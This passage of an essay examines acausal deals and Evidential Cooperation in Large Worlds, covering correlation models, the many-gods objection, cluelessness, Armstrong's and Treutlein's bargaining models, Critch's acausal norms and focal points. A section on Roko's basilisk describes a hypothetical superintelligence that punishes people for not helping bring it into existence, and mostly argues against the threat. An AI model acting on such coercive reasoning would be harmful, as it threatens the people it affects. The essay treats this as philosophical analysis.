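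The strength of the link matters less than how it varies between agents. A toy model from defenders of ECL has a million agents, of whom 10,000, including you, share your values. Each can take a dollar for its own values or cooperate, which produces three dollars spread evenly over all million agents' values. Your choice raises the probability of the same choice by 0.002 for each agent who shares your values and by 0.001 for each of the others. If you take the dollar, your values gain about $21, of which $20 comes from like-minded agents being more likely to take it too. If you cooperate, your values gain about $30, nearly all of it from agents with different values.

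If you halve both links, cooperating still brings your values more than taking the dollar does, about $15 compared with $11. But if you halve only the link with agents whose values differ from yours, cooperating brings about $15 and taking the dollar still brings $21. In this model, cooperation stops being worthwhile once your link with agents who share your values is more than about 2.9 times as strong as your link with those who don't. The real ratio could easily be higher, because whatever shapes agents' values may also shape how they make decisions. Defenders of ECL acknowledge that the size of this ratio is highly contested.

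### Could there be a correct answer?

These disputes assume that the dependence between two agents has a correct value, which a good enough reasoner could find, but one critic doubts this. Suppose Alice and Bob have read each other's programs, but the programs are too complicated for either to predict what the other will do. Alice has to estimate how likely Bob is to pay if she pays, and how likely he is to pay if she doesn't.

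Only one of those conditions will come true, so nothing will ever test Alice's estimate of what would have followed from the choice she didn't make. By contrast, if a mathematician uses rules of thumb to guess which conjectures are true, later proofs will show how good the rules are. Two reasoners could therefore agree about all the mathematics they can check and still have rules of thumb that give different answers about choices nobody made.

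Suppose Alice considers committing to a cooperative policy but decides against it because she expects, from her rules of thumb, that Bob would react badly. By his own rules of thumb, Bob would have reciprocated. They miss a deal that both wanted, and since neither has seen a prediction fail, neither has a reason to change. The same thing could happen every time they meet. In some formal models, reasoners that learn mathematics by trial and error can remain stuck in this way even as their beliefs about actual mathematics become arbitrarily accurate.

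Alice and Bob might escape by occasionally cooperating at random and seeing what happens. Isolated agents can't do this because they never see the results of their choices. If the benefit is ten times what the agent gives up, and both p and k are 1, cooperating is worthwhile when d is above 0.1. An agent that puts d at 0.6 will cooperate, a counterpart that puts it at 0.02 will not, and neither will ever see evidence that it was mistaken.

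Such lasting disagreement is consistent with Aumann's 1976 theorem. He proved that if two people start from the same probabilities, and their current estimates for some event are common knowledge, those estimates must be equal. But isolated agents may start from different probabilities, and they have no way to make their estimates common knowledge.

The critic's argument is weak for exact copies, because any sensible method will find that their choices match. It may also fail for very capable agents, if one small set of rules of thumb predicts mathematics best and they all discover it. The critic doubts that such a set exists, but expects capable agents to agree on enough of the tricks that usually work, and gives only a 20 per cent chance that the problem would prevent superintelligences from coordinating if that were their only aim. Humans considering a deal with a stranger have less reason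 for optimism, because the people who study these correlations already disagree about how strong they are.

Of the three routes, likeness requires the least knowledge. You don't need the counterpart's code, a model of it, or any idea of which agent it is, as long as enough agents think about such deals as you do. But you can't tell which agents will do their part. A program that reads code can refuse a free-rider, and a simulator can watch for one. An agent that relies on likeness has only its own estimate of d, and d may have no correct value.

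## Why attend to one possible counterpart rather than another

Even a good estimate of d is of little use until you know what the counterpart wants you to do. The critic of the story about the apple and the charity argued that, among the rare civilisations that care where apples lie, perhaps half would want the spot where you would put yours to stay bare. If they learned of your apple, they might send their money to a Puppy-Kicking Foundation. You can't tell which kind of civilisation is more common, so you don't know whether to put the apple down or keep it in your pocket.

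The selection problem is to explain why an agent should attend to one possible counterpart rather than another. Defenders of acausal deals make it harder when they appeal to a large world, because whatever makes a suitable partner likely to exist also makes rival counterparts likely to exist.

### A larger world contains more rivals

Suppose that agents who would reward you for some act arise in any one place with a probability of 10<sup>−30</sup>, and that agents who would reward you for refusing are equally likely to arise. In a world of 10<sup>28</sup> places, each kind has about a 1 per cent chance of existing. In a world of 10<sup>31</sup> places, both kinds almost certainly exist. You can then be confident of having a partner, but its rival is just as likely to exist, so your reasons for acting and for refusing are still evenly matched.

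The same holds if one kind is more common than the other. If agents who want the act arise twice as often as their rivals, they have a 2 per cent chance of existing in the smaller world, and their rivals have a 1 per cent chance. In the larger world, you should expect about twenty of them and ten rivals. The ratio is two to one in both worlds. It depends on what distant agents want, which you can't infer from the size of the world.

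Let w be the share of counterparts who want you to act. Suppose each of them is worth +10 to you if you act, and each of the rest is worth −10, where both figures already allow for k and d. The average per counterpart is then

10w − 10(1 − w) = 20w − 10.

The average is zero when w is one half. If you know only that w is between 0.4 and 0.6, the average could be anywhere from −2 to +2. The number of counterparts doesn't appear in the formula, so adding a trillion more with the same mixture of wishes doesn't change the average.

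A defender might fairly object that this example makes agents who reward pure refusal too common, since people on Earth pay for apples they want, but hardly anyone pays a grocer to leave a shelf empty. But land, energy and time you use for one counterpart are not available for another, so an agent with nothing against apples may still want you to grow pears. Such agents don't reduce the value of the apple deal, but they may make it a worse choice than the pear deal. You are just as ignorant about how many of them there are and how much they would offer.

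### Pascal's many gods

Philosophers of religion have argued about this problem since the eighteenth century. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager about God*, Blaise Pascal had argued that the possible benefits of believing in God are so vast that it is rational to bet on God even if God's existence is unlikely. If the reward is infinite, any probability above zero is enough. Denis Diderot replied that an imam could reason the same way. The many-gods objection is that rival possible gods would reward and punish opposite conduct, so the wager doesn't tell you which of them to serve. Later philosophers added gods whom nobody has worshipped, including one who sends believers to hell and unbelievers to heaven.

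Acausal deals are in one respect easier to defend than Pascal's wager. In the wager, an infinite gain from one god and an infinite loss from another have no well-defined sum, even if one god is far more likely than the other. Most proposed deals offer finite benefits, so an equally large loss from a rival counterpart that is half as likely cancels only half of the expected gain. The objection then depends on the counterparts' relative probabilities, which a defender can try to rank.

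*Common objections to Pascal's wager* (2012) responds to the suggestion that a god might reward unbelief by recommending that we weigh the evidence for such a god against the evidence for one who rewards belief. The evidence for a god who rewards unbelief is that God seems to be hidden and gave us the ability to believe only what the evidence supports. The evidence for a god who rewards belief is that he also gave us the ability to calculate expected utility, and that a great deal of historical testimony describes gods who want us to believe. According to the essay, the testimony and the ability to calculate probably weigh more. It adds that anyone who raises the objection has already accepted the wager and is only quibbling about what God wants.

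Very little of this defence applies to causally isolated counterparts. Testimony is evidence for a god only if people would have been less likely to give it had there been no such god. Religious testimony might meet this condition, because a god who intervenes in the world could have spoken to the prophets. An isolated counterpart can't have spoken to anyone. It didn't design our minds either, so we can't infer its wishes from our talent for arithmetic. Disagreement about what the counterpart wants also matters, because you don't know what to do until you resolve it.

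Other defenders of the wager would consider only gods with an established following. Saka (2001), in *Pascal's Wager and the Many Gods Objection*, rejects this restriction because a god shouldn't be dismissed automatically for lacking a tradition, and because Pascal's religion has rivals even among established ones, such as Buddhism. The appeal to tradition is even weaker for isolated counterparts. The only tradition about them consists of recent philosophy and forum posts, and a longer one would be no better as evidence, since its founders would have had no contact with the agents they wrote about.

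A preference for the simplest god looks more promising, because you can judge simplicity without any contact. When scientific theories fit the data equally well, scientists prefer the simplest, and William Lycan and George Schlesinger applied the same rule to the rival gods. *Betting on God* (1999) argues that this strategy fails but maintains that the many-gods problem has another solution.

The descriptions of a counterpart that wants an apple in the spot and one that doesn't seem to differ only by the word "not". If that word adds one bit, a rule that favours short descriptions gives the rival half as much weight. Then w is two thirds, and the average per counterpart is about +3.3. But we could equally well describe the same two counterparts as wanting the spot "not bare" and "bare". With only the wording changed, the counterpart that wants the apple now has the longer description, so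 w is one third and the average is about −3.3.

Jeff Jordan offered a more modest defence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal's Wager* call "ecumenical". He argued that if you can't tell which god is the right one, you should still choose one and hope, because an atheist has no chance of the reward. The *Notes* reply that there might be "supreme pleasure machines" that provide infinite utility whatever anyone believes, or what Michael Martin called a perverse master, who punishes those who wager for him and rewards those who don't.

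The corresponding advice about acausal deals would be to become the sort of agent that makes them, without settling on a particular partner. Pleasure machines don't undermine this advice, because a counterpart that benefits you whatever you do has a d of zero, so when the benefits are finite it has no effect on your choice. A perverse master could undermine it, since some distant agent might penalise anyone who makes deals, but it is hard to see why many agents would want to discourage favours to one another. A general policy of cooperation, such as ECL, therefore withstands the many-gods objection better than a deal with one partner that somebody has described, though you would still have to work out what the policy implies about the apple.

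### When opposite demands cancel

The simplest objection is that opposite demands nearly cancel out. One LessWrong poster argued that for every universe that rewards us for doing something, there is another that rewards us for not doing it. If the two kinds have equal weight, w is one half and the average is zero. If acting means giving up 1, it leaves you worse off by 1, so you should refuse.

The argument needs the weights to be equal, and pairing universes off doesn't show that they are. In a drawer of lottery tickets, each winner can be paired with its own loser, and there may still be a thousand losers left over. A sceptic could appeal to symmetry instead. If you know nothing that favours either direction, it seems reasonable to treat them as equally likely. This works well for arbitrary acts such as leaving an apple in one spot. It is less convincing for acts such as relieving pain,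 because evolution may give many creatures a reason to dislike pain and few a reason to like it.

A larger world also makes an exact balance less plausible. A commenter on *ECL potential objections and FAQ*, a post by defenders of ECL, finds it suspicious that anyone with precise probabilities would get a sum of almost exactly zero, because acausal influence multiplies even a small piece of evidence across the multiverse. Suppose there are 10<sup>20</sup> counterparts, and slight evidence moves w from 0.5 to 0.500000001. The average gain per counterpart is only 2 × 10<sup>−8</sup>, but the total is 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>, far more than the 1 that the agent gives up.

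That total is misleading if other agents make the same sacrifice as you. Under ECL, you should expect agents who share your values to do so, and their losses also count as losses by your values. If there is one such agent for every hundred counterparts, their losses total 10<sup>18</sup>, far more than the gain of 2 × 10<sup>12</sup>. Multiplying the benefit by the size of the world doesn't help when the losses grow in proportion. Slight evidence can therefore tip an exact balance without giving anyone a good reason to make the sacrifice.

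Even when w is exactly one half, the real totals will seldom balance. If each of the 10<sup>20</sup> counterparts is equally likely to want the act or its opposite, independently of the others, one side will typically outnumber the other by around ten billion. At 10 apiece, the net total is about 10<sup>11</sup>. You can't tell which side it favors, but both are equally likely, so the expected total is still zero and you should still refuse. The decision is harder if you can't say that both sides are equally likely.

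### When nobody can tell the sign

Philosophers call it "cluelessness" when there are considerations on both sides and no defensible way to weigh them. Suppose again that w lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and that acting means giving up 1 unit of value per counterpart. The net result of acting then lies between −3 and +1. If you treat every value of w in the range as equally likely, the average is −1 and you should refuse. But if your evidence doesn't support any particular distribution over the range, you know only that the result could be anything from a loss of 3 to a gain of 1.

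In a 2023 post, one critic of ECL accepts the theory but denies that it should change anyone's priorities. The critic imagines Alice, who wants to spend her career preventing suffering and then hears about ECL. She wonders whether to work instead for a compromise between her values and those of her "analogues", the agents whose decisions are correlated with hers. The critic thinks she should do so only if some of her analogues want different things from her, she can find out what they want and in what proportions, and this information points her to something better than what she already planned to do. The critic mainly doubts that she could ever find out what they want.

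The critic argues that Alice's analogues are almost certainly not a fair sample of cooperative agents, so studying what cooperative agents in general are likely to value could mislead her about what her analogues value. When two animals look and behave exactly alike, it is usually because they share an ancestor, and much more rarely because unrelated species evolved the same features. Likewise, if another agent's decisions match Alice's, the most likely explanation is that they have similar genes, experiences or ways of thinking, and whatever they have in common has probably shaped their values too. For example, Alice's choice after lunch is more likely to match her own choice before lunch than the choice of a cooperative stranger elsewhere in the multiverse.

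Most of Alice's analogues would then share her values, which leaves nothing to trade. The others must have come to reason like her by some unusual route, so their values are hard to guess. Predicting them would take simulations detailed enough to follow the effects of tiny differences, and the critic doubts that any gain from trade would justify the effort. A cruder attempt is more likely to make Alice a "sucker" than to benefit her, so the critic advises her to carry on as if she had never heard of ECL.

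The critic has since credited Anthony DiGiovanni with making the same case better. DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, sketches a model of decision-making on which agents are plausibly much more correlated with those who share their values than with those who don't. In the toy model with a million agents, cooperation stopped being worthwhile once the first correlation was more than about 2.9 times the second. But the critic's argument would still matter if the ratio were lower, because Alice might have a usable correlation with many agents whose values differ from hers and still not know what those agents value.

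Oesterheld anticipated this difficulty when he introduced ECL. He acknowledged that it seems impractical, given how little we know, to work out whether ECL favours campaigning for or against mass surveillance, abortion, legal marijuana or the death penalty. But he thought we have some evidence about which values are common. Alice might infer from that evidence that few agents like needless pain, though it is hard to see how she could infer what they think about marijuana.

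Defenders of ECL reply that everyone faces cluelessness. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* argues that if the world is large and our choices have acausal influence, that influence exists whether or not we think about it. Alice's ordinary work against suffering may correlate with strange events in distant places, which could be good or bad. This is a fair answer to the critic's advice, because it means that carrying on as before isn't neutral. But it doesn't help Alice choose, because she still can't narrow her range of −3 to +1.

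Doubting that acausal influence exists may not resolve an agent's uncertainty about an action's value, as a calculation from the discussion of *ECL potential objections and FAQ* shows. Suppose she gives acausal influence a probability of 10 per cent and thinks that, if it exists, the action's value lies anywhere between −5 × 10<sup>50</sup> and 10<sup>51</sup>. In the other 90 per cent of cases, she thinks the action has only ordinary effects, worth 10<sup>20</sup>. The overall value then lies between about −5 × 10<sup>49</sup> and 10<sup>50</sup>. The ordinary benefit is negligible by comparison, and she still doesn't know whether the overall value is positive or negative.

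Alice could act as though acausal influence didn't exist, because that is the only case in which she knows what to do. *ECL potential objections and FAQ* expresses unease about this policy, since anyone who always assumed they lived in a world they could understand would have to make many other uncomfortable bets.

A sceptic can more easily show that nobody knows w (cluelessness) than that w is one half (cancellation), but cluelessness supports a weaker conclusion. You should refuse the deal if w is one half, whereas if you are clueless about w, you merely lack a reason to accept and may also lack a reason to refuse.

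### Too many agents to consider

A LessWrong commenter objects to working out what possible agents want by thinking about them one at a time. The commenter says there are more possible agents than atom-femtoseconds in the universe (a femtosecond is a millionth of a billionth of a second), so using even one atom for one femtosecond to model one agent's wishes would give that agent far more than its share of attention.

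The observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms and is about 4 × 10<sup>32</sup> femtoseconds old, which makes about 4 × 10<sup>112</sup> atom-femtoseconds so far. There are about 10<sup>301</sup> possible programs of just a thousand bits, and a program for an interesting agent would be much longer. To have gone through even the short programs by now, every atom would have had to process more than 10<sup>188</sup> of them each femtosecond.

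More efficient methods of modelling hardly change this. *Acausal normalcy* points out that agents can write arguments or proofs about each other, which takes much less computation than running simulations inside simulations. Even if this cut the computation needed to consider each agent by a factor of a trillion, there would still be more than 10<sup>176</sup> agents for each atom-femtosecond.

But you can learn a good deal about a population from a sample, as pollsters do when they question a thousand voters to learn about a hundred million. If you could draw a million counterparts at random and ask what they wanted, you would probably know w to within a tenth of a percentage point, however many counterparts there were. Pollsters can choose voters from electoral rolls and question them by telephone. To sample counterparts, you would need a measure over possible agents to define "at random",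 and then some way to find out what each agent in the sample wanted.

The commenter accepts that an averaged picture is the best anyone could hope for, but expects the average to be useless. The orthogonality thesis holds that an agent of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. If goals vary that freely, what distant agents want from agents like you will average out to almost nothing. If goals hardly vary, distant agents already want what you want, so no deal is needed. The commenter thinks trade could work only between these extremes, with perhaps 10 to 10<sup>30</sup> plausible sets of preferences. The argument began with computing power but ends up relying on cancellation, so it is open to the same doubts.

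Another participant answered that a deal requires only one suitable partner, not trade with the entire multiverse. Some partners might be easy to find because they are easy to please. An agent whose ideal is an exact arrangement of molecules might still accept a large number of granite spheres in return, so you could satisfy many kinds of agents without knowing exactly what any of them wanted most.

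This would make the search much easier but also biased, because if you look only for agents who like granite spheres, you won't find those who want the granite left in the ground. The commenter replied that finding one partner is not enough, because the value of an act depends on everyone who responds to it.

### Why a particular partner comes to mind

In practice, people think about the few possible agents that someone has described to them, not a random sample. One LessWrong commenter suspects that whenever someone wants to convince you of a particular trading partner, there are many rivals they don't want you to think about, all of which would want different things from you.

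A description of an isolated counterpart is evidence about the person who wrote it, because the counterpart can't have caused the description. A rumour that a bakery is giving away bread is different, since it may have started when somebody saw the queue. Reading about an isolated counterpart, like imagining a helpful neighbour, shouldn't change your estimate of p.

Adding detail to the description of a possible counterpart makes it easier to imagine but gives no more reason to think it exists. A civilisation with a name, a vanished homeland and a strong dislike of bare windowsills is easier to picture than "agents who care where apples lie". But every civilisation that fits the longer description also fits the shorter one, so the longer one can't be more probable.

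You can check how much of a partner's appeal comes from the way it was described by writing an equally detailed description of a partner that wants the opposite. If the new partner seems just as plausible, you were attending to the original because you heard about it first. If the new one seems clearly less plausible, there is probably a reason, and you should be able to state it without relying on the description. This also helps with partners you invented yourself, since it is easy to imagine one that wants what you were already planning to do.

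Hearing an agent described can be a reason to take it more seriously if the people who hear the description can create that agent. People who read about a machine might build one, but no reader can create an agent beyond the horizon.

### Roko's basilisk

People have used the many-gods objection most often against Roko's basilisk, a thought experiment that the LessWrong user Roko posted in July 2010. He imagined a future superintelligence, otherwise benevolent, that would punish anyone who knew it might exist but didn't help create it. The prospect of punishment is supposed to make people help now, although the machine doesn't exist yet and can't affect them.

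This is a threat rather than an exchange of favours, but it also requires each party to know what the other would do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's co-founder, deleted the post and banned discussion of it for five years, which probably made it much better known. Fame is not evidence for the scenario, and neither is a vivid description.

According to the objection, possible superintelligences are as varied as possible gods. If you can describe a machine that punishes people for not helping it, you can also describe one that punishes them for giving in to threats, or for helping a competitor. Some users proposed a superintelligence whose purpose would be to prevent the basilisk from arising. You can't obey all of these machines, and you have no special reason to obey Roko's.

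The usual reply is that a machine from our own planet is less arbitrary than a distant god. People would build it for some purpose, possibly within decades. Most possible minds couldn't do anything useful, so the machines people build will come from a tiny and unusual subset of them. One LessWrong writer who takes the threat seriously adds that the machine's central demand is hard to reverse. We can easily replace a god who rewards belief with one who punishes it, but almost any machine with aims would have a reason to want to exist.

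The reply is correct that ordinary evidence about a machine's builders can make some possibilities much likelier than others, so nobody should assume that w is one half. But this evidence mostly concerns what the machine will be able to do. Companies want useful machines, but that gives little reason to expect a machine that punishes people for what they did before it existed. Even if the machine wanted to exist, it would already exist by the time it could punish anyone, and punishing people wouldn't make it exist any earlier. Yudkowsky made this objection and also argued that such blackmail would require people to know things about the future machine that they do not know.

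A believer can answer that the machine might gain from a settled policy of punishment, even if no single punishment would benefit it. The policy could benefit the machine only if people today can predict it and would act differently without it. The argument from the machine's wish to exist doesn't show that either condition holds.

Counterparts from the same planet can also be rivals. If several groups were trying to build a superintelligence, each resulting machine might prefer that you had helped its own builders and resent any help you gave the others. Whether you would be safer helping one group or nobody depends on how many likely machines would punish idleness and how many would punish aid to a competitor, and the reply gives no way to estimate either number.

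A participant in one LessWrong discussion argued that the acausal part of the story matters very little. If you expect someone to build a machine that tortures people, that ordinary danger matters far more than any influence the machine might have before it exists. If nobody builds it, you have no more reason to obey it than any of countless other imaginary monsters. The writer who feared the basilisk replied that a machine certain to exist here might still want to exist in a larger share of all possible worlds. But we have no evidence about those other worlds, and every rival machine is possible again in them.

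The basilisk seems less arbitrary than a distant god because it is causally connected to us. People living now can affect whether anyone builds it, and once built it could read what they wrote. A causally isolated counterpart has neither connection, so a defender of acausal deals cannot answer the charge of arbitrariness this way.

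## Dealing with all possible counterparts at once

A defender of acausal deals can answer the selection problem by having an agent respond to the whole distribution of possible counterparts instead of choosing among them. The agent gives each kind of counterpart effort in proportion to its weight, as an index fund buys a little of every company. This approach fits a complaint in *Who's afraid of acausal trades*, a LessWrong discussion, that most writing about acausal deals describes two entities that model each other in detail, although each could know only what its model of the wider universe implies about the other. Such a model describes kinds of agents and how common they are, so a distribution is the most that an agent could respond to.

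On this view, rival demands enter a single sum with opposite signs, and they still cancel if they have equal weight. The agent no longer needs a special reason to favour one partner, but it does need a set of weights, a rule for acting on them, and some reason to think that distant agents use similar weights and a similar rule.

### Rooms that may be empty

Armstrong built the simplest model of this kind. In it, each of a number of rooms has a stated probability of containing an agent. The agents never meet, can act only in their own rooms, and may not know how many rooms there are. Each agent has its own goal and can give up some progress on it to advance the goals of others. Armstrong assumes that the number of rooms is finite and that all agents measure benefits in the same units, so a fair deal is a one-for-one exchange.

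In an example with two agents in separate rooms, helping gets steadily harder. An agent that has already given x units of help loses x for each further unit, so giving x units loses it x²/2 in total. If both agents certainly exist, each should give until one more unit of help would lose it one unit. Each then gives 1, loses 0.5 and receives 1, for a net gain of 0.5.

If each agent thinks the other exists with probability q, help for a partner who may not exist is worth only q times as much to the deal, so each stops giving when its loss from a further unit reaches q. Each gives q and loses q²/2 by doing so. It has probability q of receiving q in return, an expected benefit of q², so its expected gain is q²/2. When q is 0.5, the gain is 0.125, a quarter of what it was under certainty, and when q is 0.1, it is 0.005, a hundredth. Armstrong calls this the "double decrease" because a less probable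 partner is less likely to be there and also gives less if it is there, since it has the same doubts about its own partner.

The same rule applies to many rooms with different probabilities of being occupied. In Armstrong's approach, each existing agent weights a benefit to another agent by the probability that the other exists. In the following invented case, you give each room an amount equal to the probability that it is occupied, and each occupant gives you an amount equal to the probability it assigns to your existence.

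| Room | Chance of an occupant | Your cost | Expected return if others give you a chance of 0.5 | Expected return if others give you a chance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Total | | 0.405 | 0.65 | 0.13 |

If the others think you are as likely as not to exist, you gain from every room, for a net 0.245. If they think there is only a one in ten chance that you exist, you lose a net 0.275, and only the deal with room 4 is worth making. You know that you exist, but you can't tell them. Armstrong similarly concludes that if you are an unusual agent, nobody who is causally isolated from you can learn that you exist and deserve more than your kind's share. Some agents will join only if they expect to gain, and each refusal gives the rest less reason to take part.

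Proportional giving follows here from the assumption that helping gets harder at a steady rate, and isn't a general law of rational choice. If every unit of help took the same effort, 0.3, you should give as much as you could to rooms 2 and 3 and nothing to room 4. An agent who splits its effort in proportion to the weights is therefore relying on diminishing returns, which are common but not guaranteed.

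### Insurance for people who already exist

Agents could avoid the double decrease if all possible agents negotiated before anyone knew who would exist, though Armstrong rejects this approach. With equal probabilities, they would agree that whoever turns out to exist should give a full unit, as though the other's existence were certain. If q is 0.2, each possible agent has a 0.2 chance of existing and losing 0.5 by giving that unit, an expected loss of 0.1. Its goal also has a 0.2 chance of receiving a full unit from the other, whether or not the agent itself exists. The agreement is therefore worth 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1 to each of them in advance.

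An agent that already exists, however, must give up 0.5 for a 0.2 chance of receiving 1, an expected loss of 0.3. Armstrong compares this to insurance against never existing, which an agent can buy only once it exists and no longer needs it. He allows that an agent could still gain by agreeing if it might be a simulation run before the real agent exists, or if it faces a large network that enforces the agreement. If modal realism were true and the agent cared about worlds that never contained it, this would be an ordinary acausal deal.

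The mere fact that an agent is possible gives you no self-interested reason to help it, so the weight on each kind of possible agent must measure how likely that kind is to exist, or how much of reality it occupies.

### One sum for everyone

ECL applies the same idea to values. Oesterheld argues that all participants should maximise the same impartially weighted sum of their utility functions, which are numerical measures of how much each participant values each outcome. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Commenting on MSR, Part 2* (MSR is an older name for ECL) likewise says that under ideal conditions each participant would follow one compromise function reflecting how values are distributed among the cooperators.

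Everyone has to maximise the same weighted sum because using different sums leaves some gains from trade unused. Suppose Alice can produce two more units of what Bob wants by giving up one unit of what she wants, while Bob can exchange the two goods one for one. If Alice gives up one unit of her good and Bob gives up 1.5 units of his, each ends up with a net gain of 0.5 units. Such gains remain available until both face the same rate of exchange, which maximising the same weighted sum ensures. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, proves this for agents whose contributions to one another add up and whose options vary smoothly.

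The theorem holds for many sets of weights and doesn't specify which to use. How common each value system is can't determine the weights alone, because there is no natural exchange rate between a unit of art and a unit of relief from suffering. Oesterheld suggested rescaling the utility functions to have the same variance, so that no one gains influence by using bigger numbers. Treutlein constructed a case in which one player would do better to stay out under this rule. Two players would each get 0 by following their own interests. Their utility functions have equal variance, so the rule selects the outcome with the largest total, which gives the first player −1 and the second 3.

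Treutlein prefers the Nash bargaining solution, which selects the feasible outcome that maximises the product of the parties' gains over what they would get without a deal. The product is zero if any party gains nothing, so the solution gives every party some gain whenever that is possible.

### When Treutlein's agents gain

Treutlein's model has a large but finite number of causally isolated civilisations. Each has a type, which covers its values and abilities. A civilisation knows its own type but not the others', and it uses its own type as evidence about theirs. All civilisations start from the same probabilities over types, and those probabilities and the rest of the set-up are common knowledge. They follow evidential decision theory, so a compromise can be reasonable if choosing it is evidence that others choose it too.

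When there are very many civilisations, what you do for your own values is negligible beside what all the others do for them. Suppose that there are only two types. Let s be the probability you give to another civilisation's sharing your type, G what your values gain when one of the other type compromises, and L what they lose when one of your own type does. Your values gain from the compromise if

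(1 − s) × G > s × L.

If G is 3 and L is 1, you gain as long as s is below three quarters. If you are certain that everyone shares your type, you have nothing to gain, however large the world is. Doubts about whether agents of the other type are similar enough to you, or use the right decision theory, likewise reduce the weight on the gains.

How quickly the gains shrink depends on how quickly returns diminish. Treutlein works out two symmetrical cases, one where utility is the square root of resources and one where it is the logarithm, so that each doubling of resources adds the same utility. His formulas give the following gains over what each type would get by pursuing only its own values.

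| Chance that another civilisation has the other type | Gain with square-root returns | Gain with logarithmic returns and a billion units of resources |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 41% | 93% |
| 25% | 5% | 30% |
| 10% | 0.6% | 9% |

The middle column shows Armstrong's double decrease again. With logarithmic returns, the first small share of a civilisation's resources benefits a neglected value so much that a deal is worth making even with a type you think is rare.

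Holders of a rare value system can benefit from a deal too. In another of Treutlein's examples, everyone agrees that three quarters of civilisations have one type and a quarter the other. Without a deal, the two types get 0.75 and 0.25. With one, they get about 0.92 and 0.39, so the rarer type gains more in proportion. The gains are smaller when each type believes that other civilisations mostly resemble itself.

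The model depends on the assumption that agents share starting probabilities. Treutlein calls this unrealistic, at least for human beings, and says that dropping it could reduce the gains further or break the analysis. To know whether a compromise benefits another type, you have to know what that type believes about you, and the model supplies this through the shared starting probabilities. It also assumes common knowledge of the framework. The model therefore shows what agents could gain once they had solved the epistemic problem, but not how they could solve it.

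A deal with everyone may also break up. In one of Treutlein's cases, three players each get 3 on their own. The first two can do a lot for each other, while the third can do little for either. The Nash solution gives the first two about 4.33 each and the third about 5.67, but the first two could get 5 each by dealing only with each other. Treutlein proves that a stable outcome exists whenever each player's payoff is the sum of the players' separate contributions to it, assuming that players outside a deal don't make threats. Here, one such outcome gives the first two 5 each and leaves the third with the 3 it gets alone.

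In evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), the agent you help needn't be the one who helps you. Oesterheld's *Invitation to comment on a draft on multiverse-wide cooperation* extends this even to agents who certainly can't help you. Whether that works depends on whom the other agents include in the group. If agents like you reason that they can safely leave out those who can't help, your generosity towards those agents is not evidence that anyone will be generous towards you. So the weight a kind of agent gets in the compromise may depend on what it can contribute as well as on how common it is.

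### Norms instead of partners

Andrew Critch's *Acausal normalcy* focuses even less on individual partners. He argues that a civilisation should work out what the "acausal economy" as a whole would value and produce that, since many others would then reward it simultaneously. He thinks shared norms matter even more than goods. Each civilisation has some influence over what the whole society of civilisations tolerates, and may refuse certain kinds of trade to discourage them.

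Critch's main candidates for such norms concern boundaries, such as cell membranes, skins, garden fences, firewalls and national borders. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. "Get my consent before entering my home" seems deeper to most people than "copy this season's fashions", and Critch thinks this is because boundaries are so basic to the existence of living things. On a larger scale, aliens should get our consent before visiting Earth, and isolated civilisations should somehow get it before filling our surroundings with copies of themselves. He also expects few norms against existing, because most species that exist want to exist.

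Agreeing on a norm seems to involve the same regress as before, since each party supports it only if the others do. Critch answers with Payor's lemma, a logical result related to Löb's theorem. Let x be the statement that everyone supports the norm. Suppose the parties are disposed to make x true if they can prove "if x is provable, then x is true". The argument then runs as follows.

1. If x is true, then "x is true if it is provable" is true as well.
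2. So if x is provable, "x is true if it is provable" is also provable.
3. By the parties' disposition, x is then true.
4. Steps 2 and 3 together prove "x is true if it is provable".
5. By the parties' disposition again, x is true.

The reasoning ends after a few lines, but it depends heavily on the disposition, and x could be almost any norm. Parties with the right disposition towards a rule will adopt it, whether the rule is to leave neighbours alone or to visit them uninvited. The lemma explains how agents could settle on a norm once they were all considering the same one.

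Critch's case for boundaries in particular rests on his judgement about what reflective beings would find agreeable, and he postpones a full argument. One commenter worries that a powerful civilisation, with little to fear from others, has less to gain from any shared norm. Isolated civilisations can't cross one another's borders, so for them following the norm mainly means respecting the boundaries of beings within their reach. This helps a distant counterpart only if it cares how those beings are treated.

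### Strangers looking for the same answer

The theory of ECL has the same gap. Treutlein uses dependency equilibria, in which every agent does the best it can given what its own choice indicates about the others' choices. He proves that any outcome at least as good for everyone as acting alone can be such an equilibrium. Agents can therefore consistently expect the Nash solution, but they can also consistently expect many other compromises, and something else has to lead strangers to the same one.

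Schelling called this kind of answer a focal point. It stands out, and each person can expect it to stand out to the others. In his example, shoppers who get separated each go to the obvious meeting place. For *The Nature of Salience* (1994), an experimental study of focal points, Judith Mehta, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden asked two groups of students in Britain open questions, such as "name a flower". The 88 students in one group could answer as they liked. The 90 in the other had to try to give the same answer as a partner they couldn't communicate with.

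| Question | Answering freely | Trying to match |
|---|---|---|
| A flower | 35% said rose | 67% said rose |
| A boy's name | 9% said John | 50% said John |
| A number | 11% said 7, the most popular answer | 40% said 1 |

The students who were trying to match did much better than chance. If you drew two of them at random, the chance that both had said John would be about one in four, compared with under one in a hundred for two students answering freely. They also did more than report their favourites, since the most popular number changed from 7 to 1 when students had to match.

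But these students shared a culture, and nobody outside it would think of John. The number 1 is more encouraging, because any civilisation that counts has an equivalent, yet 60 per cent of the students trying to match chose another number. Parties to a compromise, unlike the students, also care which answer they match on, since one rule gives more weight to art and another to relief from suffering. Each party may find the rule that favours its own values the most natural.

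Treutlein thinks the Nash solution could be a focal point because it is simple, follows from a short list of plausible axioms, and is the outcome of several models of ordinary bargaining. He searched for academic papers and found more than ten times as many on the Nash solution as on its main rival, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each party the same fraction of the largest gain it could make. He admits that Nash's fame and earlier publication may explain part of this difference. Because these papers all come from Earth, where later economists read earlier ones, they are good evidence about what an economist here will try first but much weaker evidence about what anyone else would try.

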